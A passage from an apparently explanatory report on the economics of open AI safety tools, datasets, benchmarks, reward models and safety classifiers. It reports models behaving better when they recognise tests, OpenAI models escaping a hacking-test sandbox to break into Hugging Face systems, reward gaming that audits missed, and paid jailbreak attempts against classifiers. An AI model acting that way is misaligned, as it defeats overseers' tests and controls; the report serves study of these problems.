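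Each maker also stood to gain from openness. The British institute wanted to build trust and get many people to take part, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). Results are easier to compare when several organisations use the same software. Anthropic asked outsiders to contribute new seeds, and said that giving Petri to a nonprofit would help people see its results as neutral. It would be harder for a lab to appear neutral if it evaluated its own work with a private tool.

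A licence can also restrict who may use an open dataset. In 2023, researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails, a large dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm, under a licence that forbids commercial use. A university may train a model on it, but companies may not use it for their products, and that includes the developers whose models reach the most people. The rule is hard to enforce because outsiders seldom know what data a company trained on, so it mainly restricts companies that choose to obey it.

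The MIT licence has no such limit, but it doesn't oblige a project's owner to keep publishing. The owner can release the next version on stricter terms or keep it private, although people can go on using the copies they already have. The UK AI Security Institute hasn't done this with Inspect. Its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, still carries the MIT licence.

### Do developers free-ride on safety data?

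Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argued in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that developers will collect too little of the data that makes models safer. They first classed the safety of AI systems as a public good, defining safe systems as those that people can steer and that resist clear misuse.

Some training data contributes to that safety, and they gave the example of human preference data that makes models less harmful. They concluded that developers have an incentive to free-ride on others' work developing such data. A company that spends longer collecting it may also lose customers to one that takes less care. They noted that Microsoft was the first major company to put a chatbot in its search engine, and that the chatbot behaved aggressively and manipulatively.

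A proposed public data trust would hold training data on the public's behalf and set conditions on commercial developers' use of most of it. But the trust would also fund safety-enhancing data, or find partners to collect it, and publish that data for anyone to use.

Like the Blomquist paper's claim about knowledge, the argument applies a property of the outcome to the research output. While a company keeps a preference dataset on its own servers, rivals can free-ride on the reduction in risk but not on the data. If the company publishes the data, rivals don't have to pay for the same labels again, but the company has less reason to pay for the next batch. This is a good reason for the trust to fund the data as well as publish it, since only forcing companies to publish could make the shortage worse.

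Chan and colleagues were also unsure how customers would react. If people abandon a chatbot that insults them, its maker has a commercial reason to buy better data, whatever its rivals do. They thought it plausible that people would keep using a product that enables misuse as long as it was useful. Customers seem more likely to keep using a product when its harms fall on third parties than when they notice the harms themselves.

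Developers have released some safety data without a trust. Chan and colleagues gave the example of preference data from Anthropic's work on HH-RLHF, much of which was already online when their paper came out, and BeaverTails followed a few months later. Their theory predicts too little supply rather than none, so these releases don't refute it. HH-RLHF contains answers from models far weaker than today's, and leading labs generally don't publish the preference data behind their current products.

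Labs seem more willing to release testing tools than training data. A likely reason is that preference data directly improves the products they sell, while a tool for finding faults gives them less of an advantage over competitors. Inspect comes closest to what Chan and colleagues wanted because a government funds it and gives it away, but it supplies tests rather than training data.

### How a public test wears out

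A public test is a common-pool resource because training on it wears it down, which researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented example, is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. For each problem, an AI model has to write a fix that passes automatic checks. The set tests coding ability rather than safety, but OpenAI, which released it in August 2024, says tracking such abilities is an important part of its framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities.

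In February 2026 OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, recommended that developers switch to another test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It found two problems:

- Every leading model it tried could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. The models had therefore seen at least some of the test during training.
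- OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

The audit covered 138 tasks, and 59.4% of those is 82, or about 16% of the whole test. If no model could pass those 82 through its own work, the highest possible score without remembering the original fixes would be about 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. A model that remembered the fixes could score higher, so gains above 83.6% might reflect only better memory.

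The test had faulty checks from the start, so only the contamination counts as wear. Contamination can also happen without cheating. The test's problems came from public code that many developers use for training. A developer that collects such code gets a more capable model, but the leak makes the test less reliable for everyone who depends on it. No single developer could protect the test by leaving the code out, because the others would still train on it.

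The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, didn't last long either. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test for flaws too. Much of the rise may be real progress, since models did improve, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much came from leakage.

Some evidence also suggests that contamination does less damage than people fear. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the ranking of 47 public models on original questions with their ranking on reworded versions, where having memorised the original wording should help less. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect heavy contamination, because a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on the answers fell 17 places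 on one mathematics test. However, it missed a model that they had trained on the reworded questions.

If every model's score is ten points too high, the ranking stays the same, so a customer who only wants to know which model is better can still rely on it. But all the models look safer than they are, and safety decisions often depend on the score itself, for example when a lab must decide whether a model refuses dangerous requests reliably enough to release.

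A model can also make a test unreliable without having seen it before, if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. Anthropic targeted cases where the model wrote that it was in a test, and had no firm evidence about models that recognised a test without saying so.

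Only part of this loss of value comes from use. A model can recognise even a new test by an implausible detail, and more capable models are probably better at spotting one. A test from 2024 would therefore have become easier to recognise even if nobody had ever run it.

### Why evaluators keep some questions back

Evaluators can keep a test useful for longer by publishing only some of its questions. The private questions are then a club good, because their owner can choose which models to test on them. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

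Keeping a test private makes it harder for others to use. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running Inspect Evals. The team found it difficult to get results on private test sets because each owner restricts access in a different way. The paper recommends a common, trusted system for storing and using such tests.

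Some test questions also have to stay private because of what they contain. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, pointed out that testing a model's knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves information that bears on national security. They thought research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols might be better suited to cooperation between rival states.

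Holding questions back doesn't stop every leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identified five ways in which a model can get an answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure, and a private test set closes only one of them:

- The question itself is in the training data. Keeping it private prevents this.
- The training data includes the documents from which somebody wrote the question, such as published medical case reports.
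- The test asks for a prediction, but the model's training data runs past the event and contains the outcome.
- The question is new but follows a familiar pattern, and the model fails if someone changes the names or numbers.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web or looking through files left in the test environment.

The last of these gets harder to prevent as models learn to use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the isolated environment of a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them an answer key. Angulo and colleagues cautioned that one incident, in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings, doesn't show how often this happens.

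They also checked 41 documents that report test results or describe evaluations, and none addressed all five routes. The people classifying the documents often disagreed, so this result is only a rough guide to current practice.

### What a free download leaves out

Permission to use a tool doesn't help much if users can't afford to run it or can't access the model they want to test. The four examples differ in what users must supply themselves.

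| Open output | What the user still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Access to a model, often paid, and staff who can write or adapt tests |
| Petri | Access to the model under test, an auditor model and a judge model |
| HH-RLHF | A model to train and the computing time to train it |
| TransformerLens | The weights of the model under study |

Running open safety tools gets expensive quickly. Anthropic's standard audit with Petri 2.0 used 181 seeds and two auditor models, which made 362 conversations for each model tested. Three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model. A lab that owns its models can run this at cost, while a university has to pay for every call. Volunteers who add tests to Inspect Evals often try them on only 10–20% of the questions, or on as many as $100 will buy. Abbas and colleagues warned that such small samples can miss rare but important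 cases.

Access to models is often a bigger obstacle than money. Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, but testing it before release requires the developer's permission. In September 2026 six technology companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Outsiders generally can't use TransformerLens on closed models because they don't have the weights.

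Even a tool that works on any model may work best for the model's owner. The third version of Petri has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that surrounds it in actual use. The developer has both, but an outsider may have neither. A rival lab can therefore get almost the full value of Petri on its own models, while an independent group testing those models with the same software gets less.

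### Who pays for upkeep

Open tools need constant repair, and their maintainers have limited time. Abbas and colleagues reported that the UK institute paid to develop and maintain Inspect Evals, while the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of the project's volunteers. New tests often came with errors or missing documentation, which the maintainers had to fix before anyone could rely on the results.

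In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact ran short of money for its team. It had asked the institute for enough to double the team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but the new three-month contract, worth £53,000, covered only 1.2. The team needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its targets for answering users and expected to have fewer than 45. Arcadia Impact appealed for another $50,000, which would bring its three-month budget to £90,000.

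The tool becomes rival when users need support, because an hour spent on one user's bug can't be spent on another's. Prominent users sometimes needed an answer within about 24 hours, so the team tried to keep time free for them. Even people who offered improvements added to the team's work, since someone had to review their code.

Funding the upkeep looks much more like the free-riding that economists describe than the original release does. If the four organisations that Arcadia named as users had split the £90,000 evenly, each would have paid £22,500. The appeal mentions payment only from the UK institute. Users did help in other ways, such as by reporting bugs. One grant-funded contributor told Manifund, a site for funding such projects, that they had worked seven months instead of the planned two and had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and its companion projects.

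Arcadia got its $50,000, partly from individual researchers with grant money to distribute. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda provided the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the long run.

Without the grant, the software would still have been free to download, but Arcadia expected that it might have to cut its engineers' hours so far that most reviews and repairs would stop. Tests can then fail even if nobody edits them, because they depend on other software that keeps changing. One update to a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from running. Other changes can alter a test's results without anyone noticing, which is worse when the results inform a safety decision.

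Each user would then have to check and repair their own copy. A large lab would have the resources to do this, and the MIT licence wouldn't require it to share the repairs.

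## Who can use a trained reward model or safety classifier?

The makers of reward models and safety classifiers can let outsiders use them without sharing the file, whereas a dataset is of little use to people who can't copy it. Even a free copy may not help a rival much, since reward models and classifiers work best with the model or policy they were designed for.

### Making a reward model

Developers usually make a reward model in four steps:

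1. They collect prompts and get one or more language models to write at least two answers to each.
2. A person or an AI model compares the answers and picks the better one. The developers label it "chosen" and the other "rejected".
3. They take an existing language model and change its last layer, so that it gives a single score to a prompt and answer instead of predicting the next word.
4. They train it on the labelled pairs until chosen answers generally score higher than rejected ones.

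Training relies on the formula from the 2017 paper on human preferences, which turns two scores into the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the underlying model in 1952, as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as

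loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose that early in training the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores 2. The reward model gives the person's choice a 27% probability, and the loss is log(1 + e¹), or 1.31. Later, when the chosen answer scores 2.5 and the rejected answer scores 1, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. The pressure to widen the gap between the scores equals one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.73 to 0.18. The pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore change it most.

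A reward model's training loss depends only on the gap between the scores it gives two answers. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so you can't infer from one reward model's score of 7 how another would have scored the same answer.

The computing needed to train and use a reward model is fairly cheap. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters each, and one pass through the data took 64 processor-hours per model on high-end Nvidia hardware. Using a reward model to train a chatbot took 16 processors two days, or 768 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, making the reward model costs about $200 and using it costs about $2,300. Collecting the preferences probably costs more, especially when people rather than AI models supply them.

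### Making a safety classifier

A safety classifier starts with a written policy on what to allow and what to block. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba built its classifier from a policy with nine categories, including violence, self-harm and personal information.

Alibaba's team prompted language models to write requests for each category. The team paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, for example a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from models without it.

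Several of Alibaba's Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote. On a small set that people had labelled, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most of the unsafe text and raises few false alarms. The finished dataset had 1.19 million examples, some of them labelled by people, and the team used it to train versions of its Qwen3 language model as classifiers.

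Synthetic examples can improve a classifier substantially. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* reports that 69,000 of them raised an earlier classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1. Synthetic examples also make classifiers easier to imitate, because a rival that knows the policy and has a capable language model can generate its own without access to anyone's private conversations.

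### From private weights to public ones

Current safety classifiers range from almost completely excludable to hardly excludable at all.

| Where the weights are | Current examples | What a rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| On the maker's servers, for its own products | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | The published method, but not the classifier |
| On the maker's servers, with an interface for outsiders | OpenAI's moderation service | Scores for the text and images it sends in |
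| On anybody's computer | OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma | A copy that it can run, study and retrain |

OpenAI's moderation service is free and accepts text and images. Its classifier is a version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, lists the 13 kinds of harm the service scores, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm.

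The service is free, but it is a club good because OpenAI could charge a fee or turn users away. It is also slightly rival, because each request takes computing time and OpenAI limits how many a user can send. A competing lab could in principle use it, but would have to send its customers' messages to OpenAI and depend on OpenAI to keep the service running.

Released weights remove that dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI released two classifiers under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and run them (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under the same licence. Meta's licence for Llama Guard 3 is stricter, because companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the underlying model need Meta's permission. The classifier is therefore free for nearly everyone except Meta's largest competitors.

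These open classifiers are still in use. *UniGuard* (October 2026) compares a new classifier with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, which it describes as widely used.

OpenAI has classifiers at all three levels. According to TechInformed, gpt-oss-safeguard builds on OpenAI's internal tool Safety Reasoner. The company therefore seems to decide case by case what to release, perhaps partly based on what each classifier contains. Developers often make a classifier by retraining a general language model, so releasing the classifier would also release most of that model. All four open classifiers in the table started from models whose weights were already public. Anthropic makes its classifiers by retraining its commercial Claude models, so it would have a reason to keep them private even if they had nothing to do with safety.

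### Constitutional Classifiers: one project, several goods

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the company's Constitutional AI, the method starts with a list of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how a model without safety training writes harmful and harmless questions and answers for each rule. The researchers translate and rephrase these to expand the collection, then add ordinary harmless text from contractors. They train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The second reassesses the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through.

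The paper is a public good. It includes the full rules for the experiments and the formula for training the output classifier, so a rival could build a similar system. But the researchers say they left out some details to keep the system secure, and Anthropic hasn't released the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They invited 405 people, estimated that 183 actively took part, and paid out $95,000 in total. The participants submitted 113 reports after an estimated 3,000-plus hours of work. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype safeguards refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could hardly have sold a model that used them.

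A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rate depended partly on how much the rules covered, and with the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

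Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut these costs a great deal. Their system first applies a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the numbers inside Claude as Claude writes an answer. If a is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Claude has to compute a in any case, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. On one open model that the researchers used as an illustration, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per word-piece, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also checks it and the system combines the two scores.

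The new system used 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude, as reported in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal.

The evidence that the newer system is also more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers were also offered different bounties, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. There is much more data behind the reductions in computing and refusals.

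The probe's w would be useless in another lab's model even if Anthropic published it. Each entry in w corresponds to a particular number inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another lab's model has different numbers inside, perhaps more or fewer of them. But a rival with suitable examples could train its own probe by following the paper. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data for the probe and found that using more didn't help.

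Rivals already had some of these ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note, citing documents OpenAI published in 2025, that OpenAI's safeguards also use a low-compute first check to decide when to run a more compute-intensive one. It isn't clear whether either company learned this from the other.

Anthropic can also sell the protection as part of Claude. Customers of other companies don't get it, but the lower risk of a chemical or biological attack benefits everyone. A typical customer is more likely to notice refused questions and slow or expensive answers than that lower risk. The 2026 improvements probably did more for Anthropic's competitive edge than the original protection, because they removed most of what customers would dislike about it.

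### Why a high-scoring reward model may not help a rival

Many reward models are free to download, and some score very well on standard benchmarks. For most prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. An open 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Skywork scored highest in 2025 with 84.1%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%.

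Malik and colleagues tested whether such scores predict usefulness. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Anyone who needs a reward model to choose among finished answers can therefore download a high-scoring one and expect it to work fairly well.

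The results were very different when the researchers used the reward models to train another model. They trained one version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine general tests. The table shows 14 of the reward models and leaves out three that were deliberately or obviously poor.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Tulu's score after training |
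|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores but produced the smallest gains, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. A frontier lab's own model would presumably have less in common with either. Malik and colleagues didn't try reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, because those are complicated to combine with it.

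This was one experiment with one small model, and the nine tests mostly measured ability rather than safety. But there are good theoretical reasons to expect the same problem elsewhere. A reward model learns from the answers of particular models. As training changes the model being scored, its answers become less like those examples and the scores become less reliable, a problem that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls reward shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the scores keep rising while people judge the answers to be no better, or worse. A reward model from another family may have some of this mismatch from the start.

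*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why different models need different reward models, even when the reward models make no mistakes. If a model's answers to a question score 7.0, 7.1 and 7.0, the model improves slowly, even if the ranking is right. If they score 3, 7 and 9, it improves faster. The same reward model may give widely spread scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

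Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly in how they reach their choices. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two open reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose performance improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other.

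Lai and colleagues found that the harmful reward model more often made correct choices for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a kind answer because of its bullet points. On the first benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other reward model. A model in training can then learn to use bullet points without being kind. However, the more successful reward model was a Qwen3 model, so its family connection with the model in training may explain part of the difference.

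For some newer tasks, free reward models aren't accurate enough. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. It says that training usually needs a judge with about 90% accuracy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%, and the largest open models were up to four percentage points behind. A developer that wanted the best judge would have to use it through Anthropic's interface and on its terms.

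### What a free-rider gets

The Tulu experiment gives a rough spillover share for released reward models. Both kinds it tested were free to download. Reward models from the right family, with matching prompts, raised Tulu's score by 6.0 points on average, and the three Llama ones raised it by 1.5. A developer that downloaded one of the Llama models instead of making its own would have got about a quarter of the benefit, which corresponds to a θ of 0.25.

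Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's data and training method rather than the finished file. Others already do this. Skywork published about 80,000 preference pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes how another company, INF Tech, added ratings to these pairs and trained a reward model nearly nine times the size of Skywork's. Lai and colleagues used a cleaned selection of the same pairs. Malik and colleagues combined them with the Allen Institute's own data and got higher average scores than with either set alone.

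Once the preferences are public, a rival can train a reward model that suits its own model for perhaps a few hundred dollars in computing time, so the rival's θ for the recipe may be close to 1. If a lab releases the weights but keeps the preferences private, rivals get much less. Such a release may look generous but give competitors little reason to cut their own spending on preference data.

Developers gain most from released weights when they start from the same open model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models from a public leaderboard, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A start-up that adapts Llama may find one that fits, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which build their own models, probably won't. The start-up also takes on any biases the reward model got from its base model.

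### Classifiers fit a policy

A safety classifier that reads finished text is easier to reuse across models than a reward model, because it doesn't matter which model wrote the text. A company can use Llama Guard to check the output of a model from any lab. But the classifier was trained to apply a particular content policy, which may not be the one the company wants.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied five written policies to the same set of images. Under the most permissive policy none of the images were unsafe, and under the strictest 59% were. Existing image classifiers did well on the policy they had learned and much worse on the others. Users of Llama Guard can switch off any of its 14 categories, for instance, but have to retrain it to change their structure. (Piao and colleagues were also presenting an adaptable classifier of their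 own, which performed best.)

Alibaba tried to make Qwen3Guard more flexible with a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. Strict mode treats this text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On one test, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0. Alibaba's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test, but a company with a single policy would have to choose one mode. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of another open classifier in the same comparison.

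A classifier's performance also depends on the subject matter. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 classifiers in eight areas, such as social media, and found that each did well in some and badly in others. Newer versions of a classifier covered more risks than older ones but weren't always better at the common ones.

Some newer classifiers take the policy as an input. A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes its own rules and supplies them along with the text to be classified. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with more than 80 built-in types of risk, to which users can add rules without retraining. Such classifiers should have a higher θ than older ones because they take much less work to adapt. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard also fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

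The gpt-oss-safeguard models work less well on the most serious risks. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's technical report on them says that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still be better at some complex risks, and that the new models may be too slow or expensive to run on everything. A lab that wants strong protection against chemical weapons, for example, may still have to build its own dataset.

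A rival that downloads a classifier would have to test it. Anthropic's figures apply to particular classifiers guarding particular Claude models, with thresholds that the researchers set using sample conversations. They don't show how often a classifier would refuse the rival's customers, or how well it would work with a different model. Anthropic's 2026 system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break it, and a company that relied on a free classifier for the same purpose would have to pay for similar tests itself.

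## How much alignment know-how stays within a team?

A lab that has a rival's paper, data and code still needs people who can get good results from them. Much of what those people know is tacit know-how, which they haven't fully written down. Rivals can't download it, so it may protect a lab's lead even if the lab publishes everything else.

### Skills that people can't explain

The idea of tacit knowledge comes mainly from Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even be wrong about how they do it. A cyclist relies on many small movements while paying attention to the ride as a whole, and would ride worse by concentrating on the movements. Breaking a skill into its parts can help with training, but a learner who has mastered each part must still discover how to coordinate them, which the teacher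 can't put into words.

Polanyi thought expert judgement works in much the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but needs practice with patients to recognise it. An engineer who glances at the charts from a training run and suspects a fault may be using a similar skill.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser suited the study because it either works or doesn't, which makes it clear whether a laboratory has acquired the skill. In 1971 Collins asked each laboratory for the names of others, and in this way found seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. Three other searches, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, found no more. Collins interviewed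 people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

The laser wasn't expensive or especially complicated. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, and much was written about it afterwards. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. In two other cases, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

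Some of this was deliberate. Competing scientists let visitors in and answered their questions but didn't volunteer anything, and one described telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases the people who had built the laser didn't know which details mattered. Collins later gave Physics Today an example: the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work because the wire was too long.

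Experts could also be wrong about what was necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. An American group used pieces of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, and its laser worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

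Collins acknowledged that he had chosen a field unusually suited to showing tacit knowledge, since it was new and experimental. Laboratories could also find the know-how independently. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

### Discoveries that stay with their discoverers

*Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Zucker, Darby and Brewer, 1998) found a similar pattern across a whole industry. When and where American firms started using biotechnology depended mainly on where the scientists publishing discoveries of genetic sequences worked. Anyone could read about those discoveries in journals, yet firms tended to start near the scientists who had made them.

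This research group's explanation is natural excludability. *Intellectual Capital and the Firm* (Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, 1994) applies the term to discoveries that people can learn only by working in the laboratory with the discoverers, or with others who learned that way. A firm that wants to use such a discovery has to employ or collaborate with one of those people. Patents and secrecy aren't needed to keep others out, because the discovery is hard to learn.

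To test whether knowledge simply spreads through a neighbourhood, *Intellectual capital and the firm* divided leading university scientists into those who had published with a firm's own scientists and those who hadn't. If it did spread that way, both groups should have helped the firm. The paper reports that the first group had a strong positive effect on all three measures of the firm's performance, while the second had little or none. However, successful firms may also find it easier to attract leading scientists, so success could explain some of the collaboration.

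Natural excludability is temporary but can last a long time. In *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, Zucker and Darby (1996) estimated that the best scientists' knowledge had extraordinary value for 10 to 15 years after the founding discovery of 1973. In the industrial imitation studies, by contrast, rivals usually had the details of an invention within about a year.

One reason know-how stays within a team is that somebody has to take the time to write it down. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong argue in *Commercializing Knowledge* that discoverers have little incentive to do this when a discovery isn't worth much, and many better opportunities when it is. This fits what the two Anthropic researchers said about weighing the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

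### What is tacit in alignment work

Mixing training data is one example. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that training on human preferences had made the model worse at some standard tasks. The researchers reduced the damage by mixing in some of the ordinary text from its original training, and published the weight for that text, 27.8. Anybody can copy the number, but a lab with a different model and different data would probably need a different one, and would have to know which signs of damage to look for. The choice of prompts also matters. In the Tulu experiment, reward models from the right family helped less when the training prompts didn't match.

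People also have to notice when a model is gaming its reward, that is, earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Even an experienced team can miss related problems. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in an assessment that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. Recognising the problem the first time took judgement, but another lab could now copy the idea for the test from a one-sentence description.

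It also takes judgement to recognise when a test result is an artefact, meaning that it comes from a flaw in the test rather than from the model. OpenAI had software developers screen SWE-bench Verified for faulty problems before releasing it, but its own audit about 18 months later still found many. Other labs could have done the same audit using the public files, but they needed someone to suspect that the failures weren't the models' fault.

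The order of the training stages is harder to document, because labs rarely publish comparisons of different orders. The Constitutional AI paper does explain that having the model rewrite its answers first lets it start reinforcement learning with better answers, so it has less to discover by trial and error. But the paper doesn't explain how long the rewriting stage should last for a different model, or what to do if later training undoes its effects.

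Attempts to reproduce alignment research give some idea of how much these gaps matter. In 2018 Matthew Rahtz, a programmer, reported that reproducing the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had taken about eight months instead of the expected three. In 2023 Huang, Liu and von Werra reproduced OpenAI's early work on applying the method to language models, with OpenAI's code to consult. They found that two popular software libraries handle a small constant in a standard training algorithm differently, which made the first training updates larger in one of them. Few people would think to mention this in a paper, just as the physicists didn't think to mention the length of a wire.

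Rahtz and Huang's team both eventually reproduced the original results without hiring anyone from the original projects. Computer code records an experiment much more fully than a circuit diagram, so tacit know-how probably only delays a skilled rival in alignment. But both projects were small, and few outsiders could afford to reproduce the training of a leading model.

### How know-how moves between labs

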